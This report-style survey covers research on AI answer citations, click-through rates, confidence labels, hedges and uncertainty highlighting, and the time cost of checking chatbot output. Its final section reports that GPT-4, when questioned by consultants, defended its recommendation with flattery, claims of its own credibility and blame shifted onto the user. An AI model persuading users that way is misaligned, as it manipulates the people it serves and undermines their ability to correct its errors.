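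The first two rows describe the same product but differ by more than 30 percentage points. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the Overview, which typically cited eight, so a claim with the wrong link could still pass. Their searches were also simpler, and about half were about sports. Agnoli and colleagues used questions averaging 44 words, many of them complicated. Their classifier accepted 47.1% of cited statements but was stricter than human judges. Correcting for this raised their estimate to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%.

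Most of the 11% of claims that failed in the first audit were missing from the sources rather than contradicted by them. In one contradiction, an Overview had Artemis II orbiting the Moon, but according to its source the spacecraft would only loop around it. The researchers excluded social media pages, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone accounted for about 13% of the links, so some of the missing claims may have had support there.

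The health audit also found that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a link. Adding them to the cited statements that the researchers could check gives a recall of roughly 40%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

For the leading commercial models in the audit by Onweller and colleagues, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. The pages supported the claims citing them less often, with scores of 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48% for GPT-5.4. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered GPT-5.4's score from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%.

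These scores may be too low. The software treated a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every unlinked sentence before it, including sentences the link may not have been meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much higher figures from an earlier benchmark, 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The rates depend heavily on the method, but a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

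### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answers separated opinion from fact.

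The EBU and BBC report at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The most common cause was poor sourcing, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, which affected 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information.

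The 45% is a share of answers, so it isn't comparable with the share of claims that failed in the Google audits. The judges' employers had an interest in the outcome, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences and were pressing regulators to act. That interest can't easily explain the gap between Gemini and the other assistants.

On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later study, according to ASIS International. A Polish research group repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026 (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). The EBU was still quoting its October 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*), so it seems not to have published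 a second international round.

### How often readers open the links

Anyone who looks for an invented source, such as the court decisions discussed later, will usually find out quickly that it doesn't exist. But few readers look. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on one of its sources. The researchers tracked only the first three links in each Overview, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. On pages without an Overview, 15% of visits led to a click on a search result.

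Xu and colleagues found an average of about 1.4 unsupported claims per Overview. If both samples were typical, the Overviews shown in 1,000 visits would contain about 1,400 unsupported claims, and readers would click a cited source about ten times. Many of those claims would be about minor details, and readers may not read every Overview to the end.

Chatbot users seem to check more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Participants were generally satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references. In a separate survey, one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). People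 may overstate how often they check, and those who click may not do so for every answer.

### Whether sources improve decisions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how sources affect readers' decisions. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources, and they lost trust when an explanation contradicted itself.

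For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of people had answered each question correctly.

Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both, and each participant saw all four formats. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and Perplexity supplied the sources, which were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The table shows how often participants answered correctly and how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

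| Theta's reply | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Without an explanation, sources raised participants' accuracy by about six points when Theta was right and ten points when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit on wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, participants also did better if its explanation contradicted itself, answering correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% if it didn't.

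The best format depends on how often the AI is right. If these percentages held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, its users would be correct about 69% of the time with sources only, 72% with an explanation only and 74% with both. An explanation would then be worth including even though it makes errors harder to catch, at least where errors and missed correct answers are equally harmful.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. Overall, people opened sources in about 26% of those tasks. The rate had been 64% in the think-aloud sessions, so being watched may have encouraged people to check.

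When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. They also spent about twice as long on a task (2.11 minutes versus 1.08, averaged over right and wrong answers). Clicking may not have caused the improvement, because careful people may be more likely to click. The evidence for the effect of offering sources is stronger because the researchers controlled which answers had them.

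Even after opening a source, people accepted Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. The experiment doesn't show why, but some may have missed or misread the relevant passage. Long answers would be even harder to check, and their links are often worse than those in the experiment.

### An invitation to check or a sign of having checked

Citations can help readers check an answer, but they can also make checking feel unnecessary. In the experiment, forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. But adding sources to a bare wrong answer raised participants' confidence from 4.92 to 5.43, and some wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

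Other experiments also suggest that links affect readers who don't use them. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent more time on an answer with references, but invalid links in it had no significant effect on their trust. Participants in an experiment by Warren and colleagues were most likely to feel they had enough information when an answer combined sources with wording that matched the system's confidence. Feeling sufficiently informed isn't the same as being right. (The next section covers a larger experiment, with 5,151 people, that included source labels.)

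In the health audit, Overviews with links were no more accurate than those without, so an unopened link was not a reasonable cue to accuracy. On criteria written by physicians, Overviews with sources earned 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and Overviews without any earned 40.4%. An Overview's accuracy was also unrelated to how well its sources supported its statements.

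This result means that readers of those Overviews could not have used the presence of links to pick out the better answers. Supported claims may still be more likely to be true than unsupported ones. The Overviews lost most of their accuracy points for missing content, which links can't reveal. Gemini may also have written some correct statements from memory and attached poor links to them.

Citations therefore help mainly when someone opens them, because a real and relevant source can expose an error that the answer alone would not. For readers who don't open them, links mostly add confidence, and the audits suggest that much of that confidence is unwarranted on difficult subjects.

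### Showing the passage beside the claim

A link to a whole page leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. Some systems already store a more precise location. Links in AI Overviews can include text that identifies a passage on the cited page, and Anthropic offers developers a citation tool that records which characters of a document support a statement. An interface could use this information to show the passage next to the claim.

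People interviewed by Warren and colleagues similarly said that direct excerpts would make checking easier and help them spot hallucinations. The researchers favour drop-down panels within the answer over pop-ups, which can seem disconnected from it. Chatbot users hover over references more often than they click on them, so showing the passage on hover might reach readers who would never open the cited page.

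Quoting is also easier for software to do accurately than paraphrasing several sources. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator source passages instead of another model's notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no clear change in report quality. The test covered only 50 questions, and the gain in recall is small compared with the margin of error.

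If the software had been required to quote a source for the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, it would have had to leave a visible gap or show a passage about something else, because Illingworth's paper doesn't contain that claim. A quotation can also mislead if it leaves out a condition from the next sentence, and a reader who sees only a well-chosen excerpt may not think to look for missing conditions. An experiment like the one with Theta could test whether excerpts help by comparing ordinary links with passages shown beside the claims, including some passages that don't support the claims.

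## What happens when warnings are shown to readers

A warning tells readers that an answer may contain errors. The most common kind is a general disclaimer displayed permanently on the chat page. In early 2024, ChatGPT's disclaimer read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information", as quoted in *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes such notices as ubiquitous on the major chat platforms and says they usually tell users that the system can make mistakes and that its answers need double-checking.

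### A notice that never changes

There is little direct evidence of how these notices affect readers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and others in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced over-trust. They also observe that users often accept wrong answers despite the notices already on the screen. *Caveat Lector* assumes, without measuring this, that most users ignore ChatGPT's notice. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) points out that lawyers had relied on ChatGPT to their detriment despite its early warnings, and that OpenAI was advertising "Instant Answers" in app stores at the same time.

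A disclaimer may well make people a little more sceptical of everything a chatbot writes, but it doesn't help them choose which claims to check, because it is the same for every claim.

Suppose an answer has 40 claims, two of them false, and because of the notice, a reader checks eight claims at random instead of four. The reader will find 0.4 errors on average instead of 0.2, but this takes twice the work, and each check is no more likely to find an error than before.

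The notice may also become less effective with repetition. People tend to stop responding to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. If about 6% of answers contain a major error, as OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, the same notice appears under roughly 16 answers without a major error for every answer with one. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* anticipated this in 2023, arguing that as systems improve, their mistakes will surprise people more, even though the warning stays up. Habituation to chatbot notices is plausible, but none of these works measured it.

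### A label under the whole answer

A confidence label can at least differ from one answer to the next. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested several designs on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant had to spend at least 30 seconds looking at one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
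| --- | --- | --- |
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly, indirect light | Water every day, direct sunlight |
| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 N | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug | Start at 100 mg twice a day | Start at 500 mg twice a day |

A control group saw only the answer. The other participants saw one of five indicators:

- a small label reading high or low confidence
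- the same message in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons together with a sentence in the answer, such as one saying that plant experts agree or that few sources give the same instructions.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Steyvers and colleagues had found 59% or 60% for readers of short explanations. Some of the gap between the studies may arise because each person in the newer experiment rated a single answer and people use rating scales differently.

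Readers gave answers with a high-confidence indicator an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62. Changing the indicator from low to high raised an answer's rating about as much as being correct did. Even answers marked low-confidence scored well above the middle of the scale. The researchers had attached both indicators to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators contained no information about which answers to believe. The experiment shows that confidence indicators sway readers slightly, but it can't show how much well-calibrated ones would help them.

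The choice of design made little difference. No two designs differed reliably in perceived accuracy after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Before participants learned the truth, their trust was slightly higher with the small confidence label and the source icons than with the percentage, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. On many of the measures, showing an indicator did no better or worse than showing nothing.

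Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. In everyday use, readers get no such feedback, so a reader with an unmarked error acts on a first impression, and participants' first impressions of right and wrong answers were almost equally good.

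Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with a high-confidence indicator, and they suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. The larger drop may be partly because people who had seen a high-confidence indicator started with more trust to lose.

Medical answers got lower accuracy ratings than the others, at about 3.6. Both versions of the medical answer advised consulting a healthcare professional, and this general disclaimer may explain part of the lower rating, although people may also be warier about drugs. The paper's discussion describes confidence indicators as less effective on medical questions, but the statistical tests showed no such interaction for perceived accuracy.

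Each participant saw only one short answer, shown as a picture, so they could not open any sources. They made no decision that depended on the answer. People who have to act on an answer might pay more attention to a label, and people who see labels all day might pay less. A label on a long report would also cover many more claims than one on a three-line answer about a house plant.

### What 85% means to a reader

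The interviews with eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, held in March 2025 before the experiment, suggest one reason why a percentage might have so little effect. As described earlier, the interviewees disagreed about what such a score means. Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean a 15% risk of error may decide to check the answer, while someone who takes it to mean that the system has already verified the answer has no reason to.

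Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, yet participants in the experiment initially trusted percentages least. People may like a design that makes them more cautious. One interviewee said a score would help decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is sensible if the score is calibrated. The same person would be "very mad" about a wrong answer given with high confidence and would probably stop using AI. Interviewees found low confidence on a correct answer confusing but acceptable. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has some reason to label cautiously, but if it labels nearly everything as doubtful, the label becomes another general disclaimer.

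### "I'm not sure, but…"

A hedge puts the warning in the sentence itself, so a reader is less likely to need it explained. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), some of whom later worked on the Theta experiment, tested hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and another saw answers without hedges from a fictional AI search engine. In the other two groups, some of the AI's answers contained a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

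People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than those who saw no hedges. A follow-up analysis found that they improved because they accepted fewer of the wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The general wording, "It's not clear", had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. It may also help, and the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

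Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, on right answers as well as wrong ones. Whether such a hedge helps depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *a* the drop in acceptance of wrong answers, and *b* the drop in acceptance of right ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the hedge helps when

*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*.

If 5% of answers are wrong, *a* has to be more than 19 times *b* for a hedge to help, so a hedge that makes readers equally suspicious of everything would do more harm than good. The result is encouraging for systems that make many errors or hedge mainly on the sentences that are wrong, but it doesn't support adding "I'm not sure" to every answer.

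Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports this rate for each of several opening phrases.

| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
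| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" did worse than "I would answer", which expresses no particular confidence, but the difference might be chance. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the two phrases may differ by only four people. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. A developer who wanted readers to be 60% confident would struggle to find the right phrase, because the doubtful phrases in this list led people to drop the answer almost entirely.

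In both studies the hedge applied to a single answer. In a long reply a reader first has to notice it.

### Corrections inside long replies

*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) comes closest to testing whether readers notice warnings, though it studies errors made by the user, not the model. For example, a student asks for search terms or study resources on a topic and mentions something false about it. The model may answer the request and correct the mistake in passing. Across seven models and five languages, 65.3% of replies to students and professors who made such requests contained some pushback. Of all these replies, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or agreement, and most models tended to put the agreement first.

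These replies averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. The researchers showed replies to 300 paid participants who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each participant read five replies of one type and rated the false statement's accuracy before and after each reply. To keep participants' attention on the request, the researchers also had them pick three useful search terms from each reply.

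| Type of reply | English speakers | German speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect pushback, such as calling the claim an oversimplification | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation, such as "is false" | 46.7% | 43.8% |

The table shows the share of ratings, after reading, that marked the false statement as inaccurate. Explicit wording worked better, but even after a reply that explicitly called the statement false, more than half of the ratings didn't mark it as inaccurate. Some participants may have read the correction and disbelieved it, so the figures don't show how many overlooked it. Among Chinese speakers, however, only replies that combined agreement with indirect pushback reliably moved ratings in the right direction. If the 300 participants were evenly divided, each combination of language and reply type had about 25, so results for a single language are uncertain.

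A reader might give more attention to a doubt about the model's own claims than to a correction of something said in passing. But the participants were in some ways better placed than ordinary users to notice a warning, since many crowdworkers have experience evaluating AI output and are paid to read carefully. If they can miss or discount an explicit statement that something is false, a "probably" in the thirtieth line of a report is unlikely to have much effect on ordinary users.

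### Highlighted words and passages

Highlighting makes doubtful passages easier to find, but the results so far are mixed. Warren and colleagues summarise several of them. In a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson, highlighting uncertain parts of the output reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. By the formula above, that trade-off is worthwhile only if errors are common or serious enough. Hyo Jin Do and colleagues found that, compared with plain text, colour-coding phrases by factuality made answers easier to validate and increased trust. Programmers finished faster when an interface highlighted the code they were likely to need to edit.

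In the last case, the marks predicted something the programmers could act on. Marks based on token probabilities may not, because a token can have a low probability when several wordings are possible. Villavicencio and colleagues tested such marks with 192 people, each of whom answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw the answers alone, and the other three saw the same answers with different displays of uncertainty.

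The first display was a bar with one score for the whole answer. The second was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The third coloured individual words red, with darker shades for higher uncertainty, calculated as

uncertainty of a word = 1 − probability of the word.

Readers could point at a word to see its number and could raise the threshold so that fewer words stood out.

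Coloured words made people agree with the AI more. The bar and the diagram did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less checking through web searches or the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, which the researchers think may be because the questions were difficult.

It is odd for a warning to increase agreement. Marking a few words in red may have made the rest of the text look approved, but the experiment didn't test this. Besides their level of detail, the displays differed in where their scores came from. The model generated the scores for the bar and the diagram as text, while the word scores were calculated from its token probabilities. The researchers defend this as how such systems work in practice, but the source of the scores or the look of the display could have caused some of the differences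 in results. The drop in outside checking is more worrying, because the diagram seems to have replaced the checking that a warning is supposed to encourage.

### U-Lens, from interviews to a test

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed warnings specifically for long answers. They first asked 12 regular users to think aloud while each read three texts written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The texts covered topics that most people recognise but don't know in detail.

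The readers sometimes doubted a date, sometimes a whole paragraph, and sometimes whether two sentences could both be true. Both exact figures and vague wording made them suspicious. One reader found it hard to say whether they were "actually uncertain" about a passage. To check a name or a date, the readers would usually search the web. When an explanation was unclear, they preferred to ask the model again. When a long passage seemed doubtful, they tended to give up on checking it claim by claim. They wanted to see the most doubtful parts first, with details only on request.

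In the resulting system, U-Lens, a reader sees highlights in the text and a ranked list of things to check. Opening an item brings up a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. To rank facts and passages, the researchers trained a statistical model on 7,059 labelled pieces of text, using signals from the language model as it wrote. The priority score is

priority = 1 − estimated probability that the text is supported.

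Possible contradictions within the answer enter the list separately, with a score from the software that finds them.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 imagined preparing background material for a teammate. Each checked one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same scoring model. Participants had exactly five checks for each text, and could, for example, open the relevant Wikipedia page or ask another AI model. The last column of the table shows each difference divided by the average spread of the scores, calculated here from the published means and standard deviations.

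| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens | Standardised difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total time, minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 | 0.87 |
| Time per check, minutes | 3.52 | 2.65 | 0.92 |
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.42 (not significant) |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, 0–5 | 2.75 | 3.59 | 0.63 |
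| Mental demand, 1–7 | 5.56 | 3.94 | 1.37 |

The effects are large, except for the improvement in judgements, which could be due to chance. (Some of the averages, including those for wasted checks and correct judgements, are possible with 16 participants but not with 18, so they may leave two people out.) U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but it is less clear that it helped them reach the right conclusion afterwards. Even with U-Lens, they were wrong on more than a quarter of their checks.

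The texts also contained many errors, because they came from a small model and Mei and colleagues excluded any that were nearly flawless. Of the items that participants inspected with U-Lens, 92% were real problems, compared with 50% for the sentence labels. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, so a larger share of the listed items would be false alarms, as the earlier example of a 40-claim answer showed. Researchers would need to repeat the test on more accurate text before expecting similar savings with a leading chatbot.

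U-Lens made some people doubt claims they would otherwise have accepted. Thirteen participants said it drew their attention to details they would normally assume were correct, such as a birthplace. Participants also kept some independence, following the system's main suggestion for how to check a claim in only 43 of 90 cases.

But several readers noticed that the list made them less careful with the rest of the text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to not reading the unmarked content very carefully. One person did the opposite and, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems the system had missed.

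### Too many flags or too few

Participants complained that the sentence labels marked too many sentences and left them to decide where to start. The short list from U-Lens solved that problem but made unmarked text seem safer than it was, an effect called false reassurance. A designer can trade one problem for the other by moving the threshold. The share of errors that a reader checks is

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*,

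where *r* is the share of errors that the software flags, *a* is the chance that the reader checks a flagged claim, and *b* is the chance that the reader checks an unflagged one. The next table uses invented numbers.

| Display | Errors flagged (*r*) | Flagged claims checked (*a*) | Unflagged claims checked (*b*) | Errors checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flags, hurried reader | 0% | – | 5% | 5% |
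| No flags, careful reader | 0% | – | 50% | 50% |
| Few flags | 30% | 100% | 5% | 34% |
| Many flags | 90% | 25% | 5% | 23% |

Software that flags many claims catches nearly every error, but readers tire of the false alarms and ignore most of the flags. If it flags only a few, readers check all of those and almost nothing else. Either display helps a hurried reader who used to check one claim in twenty, but it would harm a careful reader, who used to check half, if the flags led them to stop reading the rest critically. An average over many users could hide this harm, because the hurried readers' gains could outweigh the careful readers' losses.

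A better detector would help by catching more errors with fewer flags. The interface can also help by making clear that the lack of a flag on a claim does not mean it has been approved. Mei and colleagues recommend telling users what the system has and hasn't checked, and letting them switch between the list and a review of the full answer. Google's double-check feature did not highlight statements it hadn't checked, so they looked like ordinary text.

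The U-Lens results can't show where the threshold should be, because Mei and colleagues report how well participants used their five checks but not how many errors remained in the text sent to the teammate.

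## How much work checking takes and how people ration it

Fan and colleagues recorded roughly how long checking takes when they collected human verdicts to test HalluHard's automatic judge. Two postgraduates checked the citations for about 120 claims in ten answers to research questions, which took "around 10 hours for both annotators". Each annotator therefore spent about five minutes per claim if that means ten hours each, or two and a half if it means ten hours between them.

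The table applies these times, and two from earlier sections, to one reader checking an answer with 40 claims.

| Who was checking | Minutes per claim | 40 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illingworth, estimating the time to open a source and check a figure | 2 | 1 h 20 min |
| Participants in the U-Lens test, on fairly familiar topics | 2.65 to 3.52 | 1 h 46 min to 2 h 21 min |
| HalluHard annotators, on research papers | 2.5 or 5 | 1 h 40 min or 3 h 20 min |

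None of these figures comes from a law office, a hospital or a newsroom, where sources and standards differ. The HalluHard annotators took so long because they had to understand a paper before they could judge what it supported. Their task was easier in one way than checking an answer without links, because every claim came with a citation and they didn't have to find a source first.

Even with careful checking, the two annotators disagreed 7.5% of the time about whether a source supported a claim. At that rate, they would disagree on three claims in an answer of 40. Often one wanted the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words.

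Software is far cheaper. The web searches by Fan and colleagues' judge cost about 11 cents for all ten answers, plus the fees for the small model that read the results. At $20 an hour, one student's work would cost about $10 per answer, even at the shorter of the two times. The judge agreed with the students on 88% of decisions about whether a claim was supported, not far below their agreement with each other. On 100 claims about legal cases, a human reviewer accepted 86% of the judge's decisions about support. That is good enough for choosing which claims to look at, but not for a claim where one wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

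### Which claims are worth checking

Few readers will spend two hours on one answer, so they have to choose. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *L* the loss if the reader relies on it and it is wrong, and *C* the cost of checking it. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

This assumes that checking always exposes an error. If checking exposes an error only with probability *d*, the left side becomes *d* × *p* × *L*. In the Theta experiment, people who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, so *d* can be well below 1.

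Suppose someone starting a small business asks a chatbot about taking on staff. Checking a claim takes three minutes, which they value at $1. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and *d* is 1.)

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Worth a $1 check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for registering as an employer | 2% | $400 | $8.00 | Yes |
| Name of the registration form | 1% | $30 | $0.30 | No |
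| Monthly price of a payroll program | 27% | $8 | $2.16 | Yes |

Checking the deadline and the price costs $2 and leaves an expected loss of 30 cents, for a total of $2.30. Checking all three claims would cost $3, and checking none would cost $10.46 on average.

But an answer without warnings doesn't show the chances in the second column. All three sentences are worded with equal confidence, so the reader can at best apply the average chance, 10%, to each. The expected losses then seem to be $40, $3 and 80 cents, so the reader checks the deadline and the form but skips the price, which is the claim most likely to be wrong. This raises the total to $4.16.

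When every claim seems equally likely to be wrong, the rule reduces to *L* > *C*/*p*, and the reader chooses what to check by stakes alone. If the stakes also look alike, or the reader can't judge them, the rule gives the same result for every claim, which leaves a choice between checking everything and checking nothing. Checking everything is better for the three claims above, but it takes hours for 40.

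Flags can considerably change which claims are worth checking, even when most flags are false alarms. In the earlier example of a 40-claim answer with two errors, about 30% of flagged claims and about 1% of unflagged claims were false. If a check costs $1 and there are no flags, a claim is worth checking when an error would cost more than $20. With flags, that threshold falls to about $3 for flagged claims and rises to roughly $100 for unflagged ones.

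The rule also implies that people should check less as models improve. At the 0.8% error rate reported for GPT-5.2 on everyday prompts, a check that costs $1 is worthwhile only if the possible loss is above $125. A reader who follows the rule will miss a larger share of the remaining errors and cannot tell which ones.

### What people say they check

In May 2025, shortly before their experiment on confidence indicators, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot or similar AI system at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said never and 14 said always.

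The survey defined checking broadly, asking how often people took each of seven steps, including talking the topic over with a friend, colleague or relative. The most common steps were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had written. Comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating were the least common.

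Respondents could pick several reasons for checking. The most common was making sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%), followed by making sure before passing them on (52.2%) and testing the AI (39.8%). Only 38.9% chose the importance of the subject, although by the rule above it should be one of the best reasons. But more people said it would be important to know that a chatbot wasn't confident when the stakes were higher (79% for health advice, 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and role-playing).

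On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking takes too much time, or that they assume an answer is accurate until something proves otherwise. About 45% were quite or extremely confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy, although participants in the experiments were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen percent said they had received no inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, but that figure may include people who didn't notice the errors they received.

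Records of behaviour suggest that people check only a small share of answers. As an earlier section reported, about 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI Overview led to a click on one of its sources, and participants in the Theta experiment opened a source in about a quarter of the tasks that offered one. These figures are consistent with the survey, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say "sometimes". Click counts also miss separate searches, the most popular method in the survey. The survey's 96% is the share of people who ever check, and shouldn't be read as the share of answers that get checked.

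One person Warren and colleagues interviewed explained the gap by saying she would click on a source, but probably not if she was "in a rush", because checking would be extra work.

### When checking cancels out the time saved

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a large US research university about why they kept using language models they distrusted. All but one used them. Thirty-five had encountered invented content, and 31 said they checked answers outside the model, such as by searching or running the code. The students treated checking as part of using the tool. The researchers call this work invisible labour because it does not appear in usage statistics.

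The study states when a model saves time:

prompting + checking + repairing < doing the task without the model.

Suppose a background report takes three hours to write unaided. With a chatbot, prompting takes 10 minutes and fixing errors takes 15. If the writer also checks 40 claims at two and a half minutes each, the total is 125 minutes, which saves 55. At five minutes each, the total is 225 minutes, 45 more than writing the report unaided. The two methods take the same time when each check takes just under four minutes. A writer who checks only ten claims, at five minutes each, finishes in 75 minutes, but that saving comes from leaving the other thirty unchecked.

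Twenty-two of the students had given up on a model for particular tasks because of the trouble it caused. One stopped asking for research papers after repeatedly getting "fake responses" and deciding that sorting through them would take at least as long as finding the right information. Most kept using the model for other things. Thirty-three justified their use by restricting it to certain tasks, often tedious ones where a mistake would do little harm, such as formatting a plot.

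So these students seem to have rationed their checking mainly by task, deciding in advance which subjects were safe to hand over to the AI. This is sensible when nothing in the answer shows which claims are doubtful. But because it goes by stakes alone, it doesn't protect against a serious error in a task that looked harmless. When one student asked about sterilising laboratory specimens, the AI advised putting live frogs in ethanol, which would have killed them, but the student knew the advice was wrong.

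Pressure can also override these decisions. One student who normally didn't use models for brainstorming did so when exhausted and short of time. Viana and colleagues argue that people often keep using models because of workload and competition, and that continued use doesn't prove they are satisfied. The participants were volunteers from one university, and the study counted how many people mentioned a strategy, not how often they used it.

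### Asking the model itself

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick recorded what happened when staff at Boston Consulting Group questioned GPT-4's answers. The consultants' task was to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

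When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more questions, it produced a wider mix of arguments, along with claims about its own credibility. One reply contained an apology for the confusion, then blamed the consultant for not supplying financial data.

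Questioning the model this way can increase the work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes replies with large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. A reader who asks about one doubtful figure may have several new ones to check.

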